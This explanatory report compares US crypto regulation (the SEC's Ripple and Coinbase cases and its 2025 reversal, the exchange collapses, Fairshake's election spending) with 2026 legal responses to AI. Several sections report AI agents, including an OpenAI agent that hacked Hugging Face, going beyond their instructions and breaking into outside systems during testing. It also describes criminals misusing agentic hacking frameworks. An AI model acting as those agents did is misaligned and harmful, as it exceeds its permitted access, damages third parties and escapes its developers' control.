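Judge Torres's ruling protected professional investors and left the general public without the disclosures the 1933 act exists to provide. Torres answered that the test depends on what buyers were led to expect, and that small buyers may have been speculating on the market as a whole. Her critics replied that someone who buys XRP on an exchange usually knows who is behind it and hopes the company succeeds. Less than three weeks later, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same federal district court in New York rejected her distinction in a case against Terraform Labs. Two more judges then took up the question.

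| Case | Judge | Ruling on exchange sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple, July 2023 | Analisa Torres | Ripple's anonymous sales were not investment contracts |
| Terraform Labs, July 2023 | Jed Rakoff | It makes no difference whether buyers deal with the company directly |
| Coinbase, March 2024 | Katherine Polk Failla | Trades on the exchange could be investment contracts, so the case could go ahead |
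| Binance, June 2024 | Amy Berman Jackson | Binance's own sales of its token could be, but the SEC had not adequately alleged that resales by other people were |

Torres fined Ripple about $125 million in August 2024, though the SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion. Both sides appealed. By then the case was almost four years old, and a trader in New York could still get a different answer depending on the judge.

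### Coinbase asks for rules

In July 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write rules for digital assets and attached dozens of questions about how existing law applied. In June 2023, before answering the petition, the SEC sued Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency, and named 13 tokens on the platform that it considered securities. It denied the petition that December in a brief letter, saying that it had other priorities and did not consider existing law unworkable.

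Coinbase challenged the SEC's refusal to write new rules in the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia. In January 2025 the court ruled that the SEC had not explained its decision well enough to satisfy administrative law, and told it to give fuller reasons. The court declined to order the agency to write rules, which left the SEC free to choose between rules and lawsuits. In a concurring opinion, Judge Stephanos Bibas argued that the old rules fit blockchains poorly and that suing firms under them raised constitutional concerns about fair warning.

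Gensler defended the lawsuits by arguing that the law was already clear. Congress had deliberately written "investment contract" to cover schemes nobody had thought of, and the Supreme Court had called its test flexible. The SEC had issued a public warning in 2017 and won a string of cases since. Fraud was common, and waiting years to finish a rule would have left buyers unprotected. Gensler had also asked Congress for more authority in 2021, but Congress had passed nothing.

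The industry replied that a firm could not comply even if it wanted to. An exchange that registered could have traded only registered tokens, and almost none existed. Registration forms required information about directors and dividends, which mean little for a network with no company behind it. The industry also pointed out that the SEC had cleared Coinbase's paperwork to list its own shares in 2021, when its business was trading many of the same tokens. The SEC answered that clearing a disclosure document does not approve the business it describes.

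The SEC and the crypto industry were each partly right, but about different companies. Start-ups that sold tokens to fund their own projects had fair warning after 2017, and judges mostly sided with the SEC in those cases. Exchanges had a much stronger complaint, because federal judges disagreed about whether trades between strangers counted as securities transactions.

### How the policy reversed

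President Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and Gensler resigned that day. Within about a month the SEC had set up a crypto task force under Peirce, withdrawn accounting guidance that discouraged banks from holding customers' crypto, and agreed to end the Coinbase case. It dropped its suits against Kraken in March and Binance in May, and closed investigations of other firms without charges. In its Coinbase filing, the SEC said it was reforming its approach and that its decision to end the case did not reflect any view of the merits.

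Repealing a formal rule would have taken much longer, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, and give reasons that will stand up in court. Ending a lawsuit takes a commission vote and a short filing. The SEC ended the Coinbase case "with prejudice," so a future chair cannot revive the same claims but could sue over later conduct.

The SEC mainly abandoned cases over alleged failures to register, but it kept suing people it accused of lying to buyers. In spring 2025 it brought fraud cases over Unicoin and PGI Global, which had allegedly raised about $100 million and $198 million. Neither political party defends fraud, whereas an exchange's duty to register depended on a disputed reading of a 1946 Supreme Court decision.

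The Ripple case showed a limit to how much an agency can undo. In May 2025 the company and the SEC agreed to cut the fine to $50 million and lift the court's order against further violations. Judge Torres refused, because the parties to a case cannot cancel a final judgment by agreement. In August both sides dropped their appeals, leaving the order and the original fine of about $125 million in force.

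### What has replaced the lawsuits

The SEC has since relied heavily on guidance, which explains how an agency reads the law but does not bind courts. During 2025 its staff said in statements that most meme coins, certain stablecoins and some kinds of staking (locking up tokens to help run a network in return for payment) fall outside securities law. In March 2026 the SEC published a broader interpretation, which the CFTC joined. It sorted crypto assets into five groups and treated only tokenised versions of ordinary securities as securities in themselves. Other tokens could still be sold through an investment contract, as citrus groves were, and the SEC described how such a contract could end. Paul Atkins, Gensler's successor, also promised formal rules with exemptions for new token projects.

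The CFTC declared Bitcoin a commodity in 2015, but it has full powers only over derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on an asset's price. For ordinary purchases of crypto, it can pursue only fraud and manipulation. It still brought 47 digital-asset cases in its 2023 fiscal year, almost half of all the cases it brought, and took part in a settlement of more than $4 billion with Binance in November 2023. In December 2025 it moved towards supervising ordinary purchases by allowing exchanges already registered with it to offer them.

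The Senate refused to advance the CLARITY Act in September 2026, which left both agencies working from their older statutes. The industry's present freedom rests largely on how the agencies interpret those statutes, and a less friendly chair could withdraw that interpretation about as quickly as Atkins's SEC dropped the lawsuits. Crypto firms complained for years about policy that depended on agency discretion, and the policy they now like is vulnerable for the same reason.

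### The FTC turns to AI

The FTC's main statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, is older than the SEC's. Since Congress amended it in 1938, it has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost any business. The FTC used it in 2023 to open an inquiry into OpenAI over data security and false statements about people, but the inquiry had produced no public case by the time Biden left office.

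A series of accidents prompted the current investigation. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) turned out to have hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Other developers disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond their instructions and broken into outside websites. On September 30, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House a day earlier (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The inquiry had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

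On October 14 the FTC sent the two companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for collecting evidence before an agency decides whether to sue. Each ran to more than 50 pages, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Marketing materials would matter most in a deception case, because the agency could compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew.

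Twelve days later, on the day Anthropic was pitching its share offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but the agency named only Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

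The FTC had not announced any charges when it sent these demands, so nobody outside the agency knew which legal theory it would adopt. Meanwhile, a presidential task force co-chaired by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents immediately. That is closer to an advance rule than anything the SEC wrote for crypto, but an announcement gives companies much less to challenge or rely on than a formal rule.

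### Eleven states sue OpenAI

Florida went first when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, after an inquiry that he had widened to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The complaint's ten counts include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability (responsibility for a defective product without proof of carelessness) and public nuisance (Tech Times, 2026, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*). Uthmeier also wants Altman to pay personally.

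Eight more attorneys general sued on October 14, in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that they filed in their own state courts but shared lawyers and long passages of text. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23 over harmful advice and a chatbot it called addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California followed in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

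The October complaints mainly allege deception. The Arizona Attorney General's Office titled its announcement *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The states say that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people planning suicide or violence. They cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age rating it claimed for its app. They also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

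The states added the hacking incidents to this consumer case. One complaint refers to "cyberhacking agents," and Idaho's warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse," according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

OpenAI responded that no system is perfect, that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections," and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, so the complaints may describe an older product, though the states doubt that the new one is safer. On agents, OpenAI said it was reviewing its "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident. In three private suits over a 2025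 mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues more bluntly that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

State consumer laws suit this kind of campaign. Many allow a penalty for each violation, which adds up quickly for a product with millions of users, and the state often doesn't have to prove that a particular person lost anything. These laws also help keep cases in state court. Florida's suit was in federal court by July (Breckenridge 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*), but a federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so the move took up a good part of the summer without settling anything about AI.

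The attorneys general have a recent success to copy. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion in a settlement with nearly every state and to strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement came about three years after 42 attorneys general brought the first large group of suits. Lawsuits under general statutes can change how a product works if enough states join and the company would rather settle than risk a verdict.

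### Can consumer law reach a dangerous model?

Under the FTC's standard, deception requires a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A developer could release a model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software and say so plainly on its website. If a criminal then bought access and shut down a hospital, a deception claim would fail because the developer had told no lies. A company facing only that standard can comply by promising less, as it can under California's SB 53.

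An unfairness claim is more promising. Since 1994 the statute has defined an unfair practice as one that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. "Likely to cause" means the FTC can act before anyone is injured. The hospital's patients could not have avoided the injury by reading the website. A developer would reply that patients are not its consumers, but courts have allowed such claims. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company responsible for a website that let people create checks without proving they controlled the bank account. Most of the people injured were account holders who had never used the site.

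The last part of the definition is the main obstacle. The same model might help thousands of hospitals find and repair their own flaws, and a judge would have to weigh those benefits against a disaster that may never happen. Judges can weigh benefits against harm fairly well for a bad check website, where they have a record of complaints and a known sum of losses. They have no comparable evidence for a model that nobody has yet misused.

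Consumer law is also harder to apply to some of the hacking incidents because they involved models that companies were still testing and had not released. No customer had bought those models or relied on any claim about them. Iowa tries to bring that conduct under consumer law with its count on testing, and the ruling on that count will show how broadly a judge is willing to read the word "trade."

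Public nuisance covers harm to the public at large, so a state doesn't have to show that any victim was a customer. Some judges have been wary of how broad it is. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the doctrine does not govern the sale of lawful products. Other opioid companies paid large settlements before courts could decide. A nuisance claim over an AI agent that broke into a company's computers looks stronger than one over a chatbot's advice, because the developer was running the agent.

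Even a state that wins its lawsuit can get only what a court can order. In September 2026, Uthmeier asked a Highlands County judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argued that OpenAI could hardly object, because its own leaders had endorsed slowing down: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." He also asked the judge to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT and to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

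The request for "independent safety guardrails" would be harder to write as an order than the request about minors. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, because it required a reasonable data security programme without naming specific acts to do or avoid. That decision does not bind a Florida state judge, who would nevertheless face the same problem. Someone would have to choose the tests, the testers and the passing mark, and a county court has no staff for that. Even if the court tried, its order would apply only to OpenAI, and other developers could continue as before.

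AI developers are also unlikely to avoid liability by arguing, as crypto firms did, that nobody gave them clear rules. After hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel chain's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, Wyndham objected that the FTC had never said what security it required. The Third Circuit, which later heard Coinbase's petition, rejected the argument in 2015. It held that Wyndham needed fair warning only of what the statute meant, and that a firm hacked repeatedly could have seen the risk. A developer whose agents have already broken into other companies would be in much the same position.

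### Could the AI cases disappear too?

The FTC has already regulated an AI company by bringing a case instead of writing a rule. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to produce fake product reviews. The case rested largely on what the tool let people do, since Rytr had not written the false reviews on its own account. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, voted against it. The FTC settled with Rytr that year, but in July 2025 the Trump administration told the agency to review past cases that might burden AI innovation, and in December the agency cancelled the Rytr order. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC and is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, is on record against treating a tool as unlawful because people can misuse it. He could still bring a case about misleading safety claims, or about damage that AI agents did without any human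 asking them to, without contradicting himself.

The Rytr order was easier to cancel than the Ripple judgment because the FTC could reopen its own order, while changing Judge Torres's judgment required a court. Advocates who want AI enforcement to last should therefore prefer a court judgment, even a modest one, to an ambitious settlement that the agency alone controls. The FTC also has weak remedies. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its usual way of winning refunds in federal court.

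A change of party in the White House is less likely to end the AI cases than it was to end the SEC's crypto cases. By 2024, crypto enforcement had become the policy of Democratic appointees, and Republicans campaigned against it. But a Republican administration opened the current FTC inquiry, and nine of the eleven states suing OpenAI have Republican attorneys general. California and Arizona, whose attorneys general are Democrats, make similar claims. A Democratic president in 2029 would have little reason to drop a case against an AI company just because Republicans had started it.

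The federal cases are more likely to end in a bargain with the companies. An agency can open or close an investigation at will, and Anthropic already says the government singles it out. If firms come to believe that their standing with the White House decides who faces subpoenas, they will spend more effort on that relationship than on safety. The SEC raised the suspicion that political favor can also end cases when it dropped its crypto cases under a president the industry had helped elect.

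No single official can end the state suits, and crypto provides limited evidence of how much that matters. On the day the SEC sued Coinbase in 2023, ten states also acted against the company over its staking service. Several of them dropped their cases after the SEC dismissed its own in 2025. But that April, less than two months after the SEC's dismissal, Oregon's attorney general filed a new suit against Coinbase over unregistered securities, saying that states had to fill the gap federal regulators had left.

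## Did crypto's collapses lead to stricter rules?

The SEC brought more crypto cases in the year after FTX failed than in any other, but Congress passed no crypto statute until July 2025, 32 months after the bankruptcy. FTX's failure stalled the leading bill because the company's founder had promoted it. Japan passed laws after both of its large exchange thefts, and its rules later protected customers of FTX's Japanese arm. Elsewhere, the collapses mostly helped advance rules that officials were already writing. The AI incidents of 2026 have so far led mainly to advice, hearings and draft bills.

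### How a disaster can change the law

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy to learn how issues reach the top of Congress's agenda. He concluded that a law becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, and that they rarely do so for long. A "focusing event," such as a disaster, can start this process by forcing officials to notice the problem.

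Kingdon also counted symbols that catch on and policymakers' personal experiences as focusing events. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, would count only sudden events with a definite time and place. These events must also be rare and harmful, affect a particular community, and become known to officials and the public at the same time. He looks for their effects over the next two years, and finds that they can break a deadlock or accelerate an existing trend but do not create policies by themselves. His earlier book, *After Disaster*, found that the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to less change because its effects were hard to see and opinion on nuclear power had already polarised.

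Birkland admits that nobody can tell how much attention an event will get until afterwards, so the theory is better at explaining laws than at predicting them. For crypto, it suggests checking whether a proposal existed before each collapse and who was promoting it.

### What failed, and who lost

The Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox halted withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy in February 2014. It reported that 750,000 of its customers' bitcoins and 100,000 of its own were missing, together worth nearly $500 million. Thieves had been draining its accounts since 2011. The company later found 200,000 bitcoins in an old wallet, but customers, most of them outside Japan, waited about ten years for repayment.

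TerraUSD, which collapsed in May 2022, was a stablecoin without enough dollars in reserve to redeem it. Its issuer, Terraform Labs, let anyone swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created tokens called Luna. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it and keep two cents, and that buying pushed the price back up. The arrangement depended on Luna's price. With Luna at $80, redeeming 80 TerraUSD created one new Luna, but at one cent it created 8,000. When holders rushed to redeem, the new tokens drove Luna's price down, so each later redemption created still more. Within a week, Luna's supply rose from about 350 million to more than 6 trillion, and the two tokens together lost roughly $40 billion in value.

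Many TerraUSD holders were small savers, drawn by a linked service that paid almost 20 percent interest. The crash set off a wider selloff of more than $500 billion, according to Fortune (2022). It also exposed risky borrowing at the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital and the crypto lenders Celsius and Voyager. All three failed, so people who had never owned TerraUSD lost money too.

FTX went bankrupt that November, after customers tried to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay. It had passed their money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. American Action Forum's *The Collapse of FTX* put the shortfall at an estimated $8 billion.

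The collapses also needed different remedies. Secure storage might have protected Mt. Gox's customers, and a ban on using customers' deposits would have addressed FTX, but neither would have helped people holding TerraUSD, which failed because of its design.

### What Japan's rules meant for FTX's customers

Japan's parliament passed a licensing law for exchanges in May 2016. The law, which took effect in April 2017, required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own and submit to inspection. The collapse of Mt. Gox was only one reason for the law. In 2015, the G7 governments and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, had both called for oversight of exchanges. Japan might have licensed exchanges even without the collapse, though perhaps with less concern for customers' deposits.

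In January 2018, hackers stole about $530 million in tokens from Coincheck, a Japanese exchange that was allowed to operate while it waited for its licence. Coincheck had kept the tokens in a wallet connected to the internet. Parliament tightened the law in 2019, and the new rules required exchanges to hold at least 95 percent of customers' crypto offline and to put customers' cash in trust.

FTX bought a licensed Japanese exchange in 2022 and renamed it FTX Japan. When the parent company collapsed, Japanese regulators suspended the subsidiary's business. FTX Japan held about 19.6 billion yen in cash and more than $138 million in digital assets, according to The Paypers. It had kept customers' assets separate, so those assets were not absorbed into the American bankruptcy. CoinGeek reported that withdrawals resumed on February 21, 2023, a little over three months after the collapse. Bloomberg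 (2023) suggested that this could count as a victory for Japan's regulator. Most other FTX customers waited until 2025, when a bitcoin cost more than $80,000, and received cash based on November 2022 prices, when a bitcoin cost about $17,000.

This is good evidence that the rules worked, though it comes from one subsidiary. FTX had owned the business for only about seven months, so its managers may have had little time to mix the Japanese funds with FTX's own.

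New York's licensing requirement had similar but less consistent results. FTX's American exchange had no licence there and did not serve New Yorkers, but Celsius, also unlicensed, took deposits from thousands of them.

### Rules that officials were already writing

The table lists the main collapses and how far official work had progressed just before each one. It includes Japan's separate stablecoin law, which lets banks, fund transfer firms and trust companies issue the coins (Financial Services Agency, 2022).

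| Collapse | Government | Position beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, February 2014 | New York | Regulator held hearings in January 2014 | BitLicense, June 2015 |
| Mt. Gox, February 2014 | Japan | No bill | Exchange licensing law, May 2016 |
| Coincheck, January 2018 | Japan | No bill | Stricter custody law, May 2019 |
| TerraUSD, May 2022 | Japan | Stablecoin bill already in parliament | Stablecoin law, June 2022 |
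| TerraUSD, May 2022 | South Korea | Several bills pending | User protection law, mid-2023 |
| TerraUSD, May 2022 | European Union | Final negotiations on MiCA | MiCA, May 2023 |
| FTX, November 2022 | United States | Leading Senate bill had industry support | No crypto statute until July 2025 |

In five of the seven rows, officials had begun work before the collapse. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because most legislatures had some crypto bill pending by 2022, so almost any disaster would have happened with one already under way.

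The European Commission proposed the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, before TerraUSD or FTX collapsed, largely because Facebook had announced plans for a global digital currency in 2019. Negotiators reached a deal on June 30, 2022, seven weeks after TerraUSD collapsed, and the French finance minister said that recent events had confirmed the need for the law. But the timing alone doesn't show that the collapse prompted the deal, because June 30 was also the last day of France's six-month turn chairing the member states' side of the talks, and governments like to finish negotiations before their turn ends. FTX failed too late to shape the law. National governments' representatives had endorsed the full text a month earlier, in October 2022, although Parliament didn't hold its final vote until April 2023.

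In the United States, the leading proposal was the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman introduced in August 2022. It would have required trading platforms to register with the CFTC and safeguard customers' assets, according to Thomson Reuters. Bankman-Fried had helped shape the bill, and Fortune (2022) reported that the CFTC's chair, Rostin Behnam, had met him ten times about an application from his company.

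After FTX collapsed, the bill's sponsors argued that the collapse proved the need for oversight. Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says* reported that Behnam told senators the bill could in theory have kept FTX and Alameda in check. But it probably would not have protected most of FTX's customers, because the main exchange operated from the Bahamas and did not officially serve Americans.

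Congress therefore had a disaster and a drafted remedy at the same time, which in Kingdon's account should make a law more likely. But Kitco News' *Sens Stabenow and Boozman push for final crypto bill* (2022) warned that Bankman-Fried's support might cripple the bill. Senators could hardly present it as the answer to FTX's collapse when FTX's founder had campaigned for it. According to The Block's *Bankman-Fried-backed bill on hold until next Congress, says Senate chair*, Stabenow confirmed in December that the bill would wait for the next Congress. It never became law.

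Memories of the collapses also faded before Congress acted. *Move Fast and Break Everything* describes crypto as "politically radioactive" after FTX, yet the GENIUS Act passed less than three years later. A September 2022 draft by House negotiators would have banned new coins like TerraUSD for two years. The GENIUS Act requires approved issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every coin, but it only orders a study of coins designed like TerraUSD.

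### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, officials faced hacks that developers' own models carried out during tests, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. They also faced criminals and state-backed hackers who used AI to attack more targets. These attackers relied on "agentic offensive frameworks," software that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Security testers had built the frameworks to find weaknesses in their clients' systems.

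The best-known framework is Artex. In a November notice, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that attackers had misused it since at least August and had sometimes gained high-level access to a network within three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial firms exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Artex's developer withdrew the code in October, but others had already copied it.

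On November 3, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the agency had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

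Officials responded to the criminal attacks with advice for potential victims. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, told organisations to install security updates quickly, expose fewer machines to the internet and rehearse their response to a break-in. Swiss, Italian and German authorities issued similar alerts, according to Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026). CISA's alert places no duty on AI developers. This fits the agencies' view that old weaknesses are the problem, since the obvious remedy is to fix them.

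The developers' own accidents led more directly to talk of regulation. At a House hearing on December 2, Democrats promised investigations and new rules, and Representative Maxwell Frost argued that companies building models able to hack must also secure their own systems. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know first where existing laws fell short. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, has one such gap. Johnson (2026) explained in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that criminal liability requires someone to intend the unauthorised access, and in many of these incidents nobody had asked the AI agent to break in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, replied that people had still designed the tests and issued the passwords, so the law could hold them to reasonable care.

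### Did the incidents cause the AI bills?

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two AI safety bills. One requires a state agency to approve independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. The Hugging Face attack two months earlier may have won votes for the bills, but they passed when they did because legislators had introduced them in early 2025 and California's two-year legislative session finished at the end of August.

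LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that, by contrast, a resignation largely motivated a bipartisan Senate bill, according to people close to the talks. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned, had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Kingdon might have called the resignation a symbol that caught on, but Birkland's definition would exclude it, because a resignation harms nobody. Facebook's currency plan helped prompt MiCA in much the same way. A warning can apparently start a bill without a disaster, which matters for AI because the first disaster could be too large to learn from.

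Other measures cite the attacks more plainly. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the Director of National Intelligence in November, citing AI-assisted intrusions in Japan and AI's discovery of obscure software bugs (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connected another bipartisan proposal, for a board to review cyber and AI incidents, with a series of technology outages. Yet officials attributed most of those outages to technical faults (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), so legislators can respond to an event before anyone has established its cause.

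The October emergency over PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, has had little visible effect on policy. Researchers using AI models found two critical flaws in PHP, and its maintainers quickly released fixes. Some large websites limited access while they updated, but no mass attack had followed by late October. The emergency was closer to a near miss than to FTX's collapse, and it left no large group of victims to press for a law. Greig and Smalley link the senators' remark about obscure bugs to an alert about a different flaw, Java4Shell.

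It is too early to say how much the incidents will change the law. Birkland's two-year period for the Hugging Face attack runs until July 2028. The Democrats' promises also followed an election in which anger at AI played a large part, so the attacks may not be the only reason for them. The number of attacks is uncertain too. CISA would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*), so a rise in reports could partly be due to agencies looking harder.

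The content of any eventual law may be better evidence of what caused it than its date. Japan's 95 percent offline rule fits the Coincheck theft so closely that the connection is hard to doubt. For AI, a similarly close match would be a duty to secure the systems in which companies test their models, or Senator Josh Hawley's suggestion of making developers criminally liable when their agents hack. By contrast, the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which three House members released in November, relies partly on published safety frameworks, an idea California had already enacted in 2025.

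An AI company could also damage a bill it supports, as FTX did. On September 9, OpenAI urged Congress to "act now" on AI safety legislation. A day later, news emerged that Hawley planned a Senate investigation into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI caused a much worse accident, a federal bill it had supported could become as hard to defend as the Stabenow–Boozman bill was in December 2022.

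## What did crypto's election spending achieve?

Most of the candidates that crypto super PACs backed in 2024 and 2026 won, mainly because the PACs backed so many who were going to win anyway. In the close general elections of 2026, most of their candidates lost. The money probably did more to change how politicians approached crypto before the elections than to change who won, although its effect on politicians is much harder to measure.

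### How Fairshake works

The industry's main super PAC is Fairshake. It has two affiliates whose names don't mention crypto: Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Three companies supply almost all the money. *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake had $64 million left over from 2024 and had raised another $129 million by early 2026. Of the new money, Coinbase gave $56 million, Ripple $48 million and Andreessen Horowitz $24 million. Coinbase and Ripple were both fighting SEC lawsuits during the 2024 campaign.

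Fairshake's advertisements rarely mention crypto. In 2024 they focused on subjects such as economic growth and social security, as CryptoSlate noted. Few voters choose a senator based on token rules, so the committees advertise on whatever might sway voters. Voters who saw these advertisements had expressed no view on crypto, though Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, declared after the 2024 results that "the crypto voter has spoken decisively," according to Newsio (2024).

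The committees support both parties. Fairshake's defenders told Axios for *GOP to crypto* (2026) that it rewards allies and punishes critics in either party. In 2024 it spent about $10 million each to help Democrats Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona win Senate seats. Protect Progress also spent almost $1 million on Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat who won her primary and then her House seat (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Spending has more effect in a primary like that one, because the dominant party's nominee usually wins the seat.

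By 2026, crypto's election spending had shifted toward Republicans. White counted $125.5 million that helped Republicans and $45 million that helped Democrats, and found that no Democrat got much more than $1 million in a general election. Some donors still thought Fairshake was too even-handed. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who run the exchange Gemini, gave it $5 million in 2024 and nothing for 2026. They gave more than $21 million to the Digital Freedom Fund, a new committee for candidates who support President Trump.

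Fairshake spends its largest sums against a few opponents. Early in 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a House Democrat who lost California's Senate primary. It then turned to Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of the industry's strongest critics. Defend American Jobs spent about $40.1 million (Common Dreams, 2024) on Brown's Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, who won. That was 30 percent of the $132.9 million that crypto committees spent in the cycle. A Fairshake spokesman said of Brown, "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Armstrong drew a broader lesson, that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

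### How to win nine races in ten

Fairshake claimed that its candidates won 91 percent of their races in 2024. After the 2026 midterms, a spokesman told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White checked the 2026 claim by separating close races from the rest. Her totals differ from Fairshake's by a race or two, which hardly affects the percentage.

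| Fairshake's 2026 races, as White counted them | Races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100 percent |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56 percent |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91 percent |

If the money had no effect and each competitive race was an even bet, Fairshake would have expected to win all 74 safe races and nine of the other 18, for a total of 83, or 90 percent. It won 84. With only 18 close races, luck alone could easily shift the total by two or three in either direction.

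Assuming even odds may be slightly unfair to Fairshake. Most of its general-election money backed Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so some of its candidates probably started behind. Its reputation may also have kept strong challengers out of some of the 74 safe races, though nobody has shown this.

Counting races also gives a race with $150,000 of spending the same weight as one with $60 million. If a committee spends $150,000 on each of nine safe candidates and $40 million on a tenth who loses, it wins 90 percent of its races, but 97 percent of its money has been spent on the loser. Fairshake's spending was somewhat similar. Crypto committees together spent almost identical sums of about $150,000 on each of 26 seats, and White estimates that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went toward losing campaigns.

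That second measure also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on Ohio. Fairshake had put more than $55 million into the state by late October, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending to Beat Sherrod Brown* (2026). Outside Ohio, roughly three-quarters of its money went to winners. The 10 wins in 18 competitive races are the most useful figure, since only those races could show whether the money made a difference.

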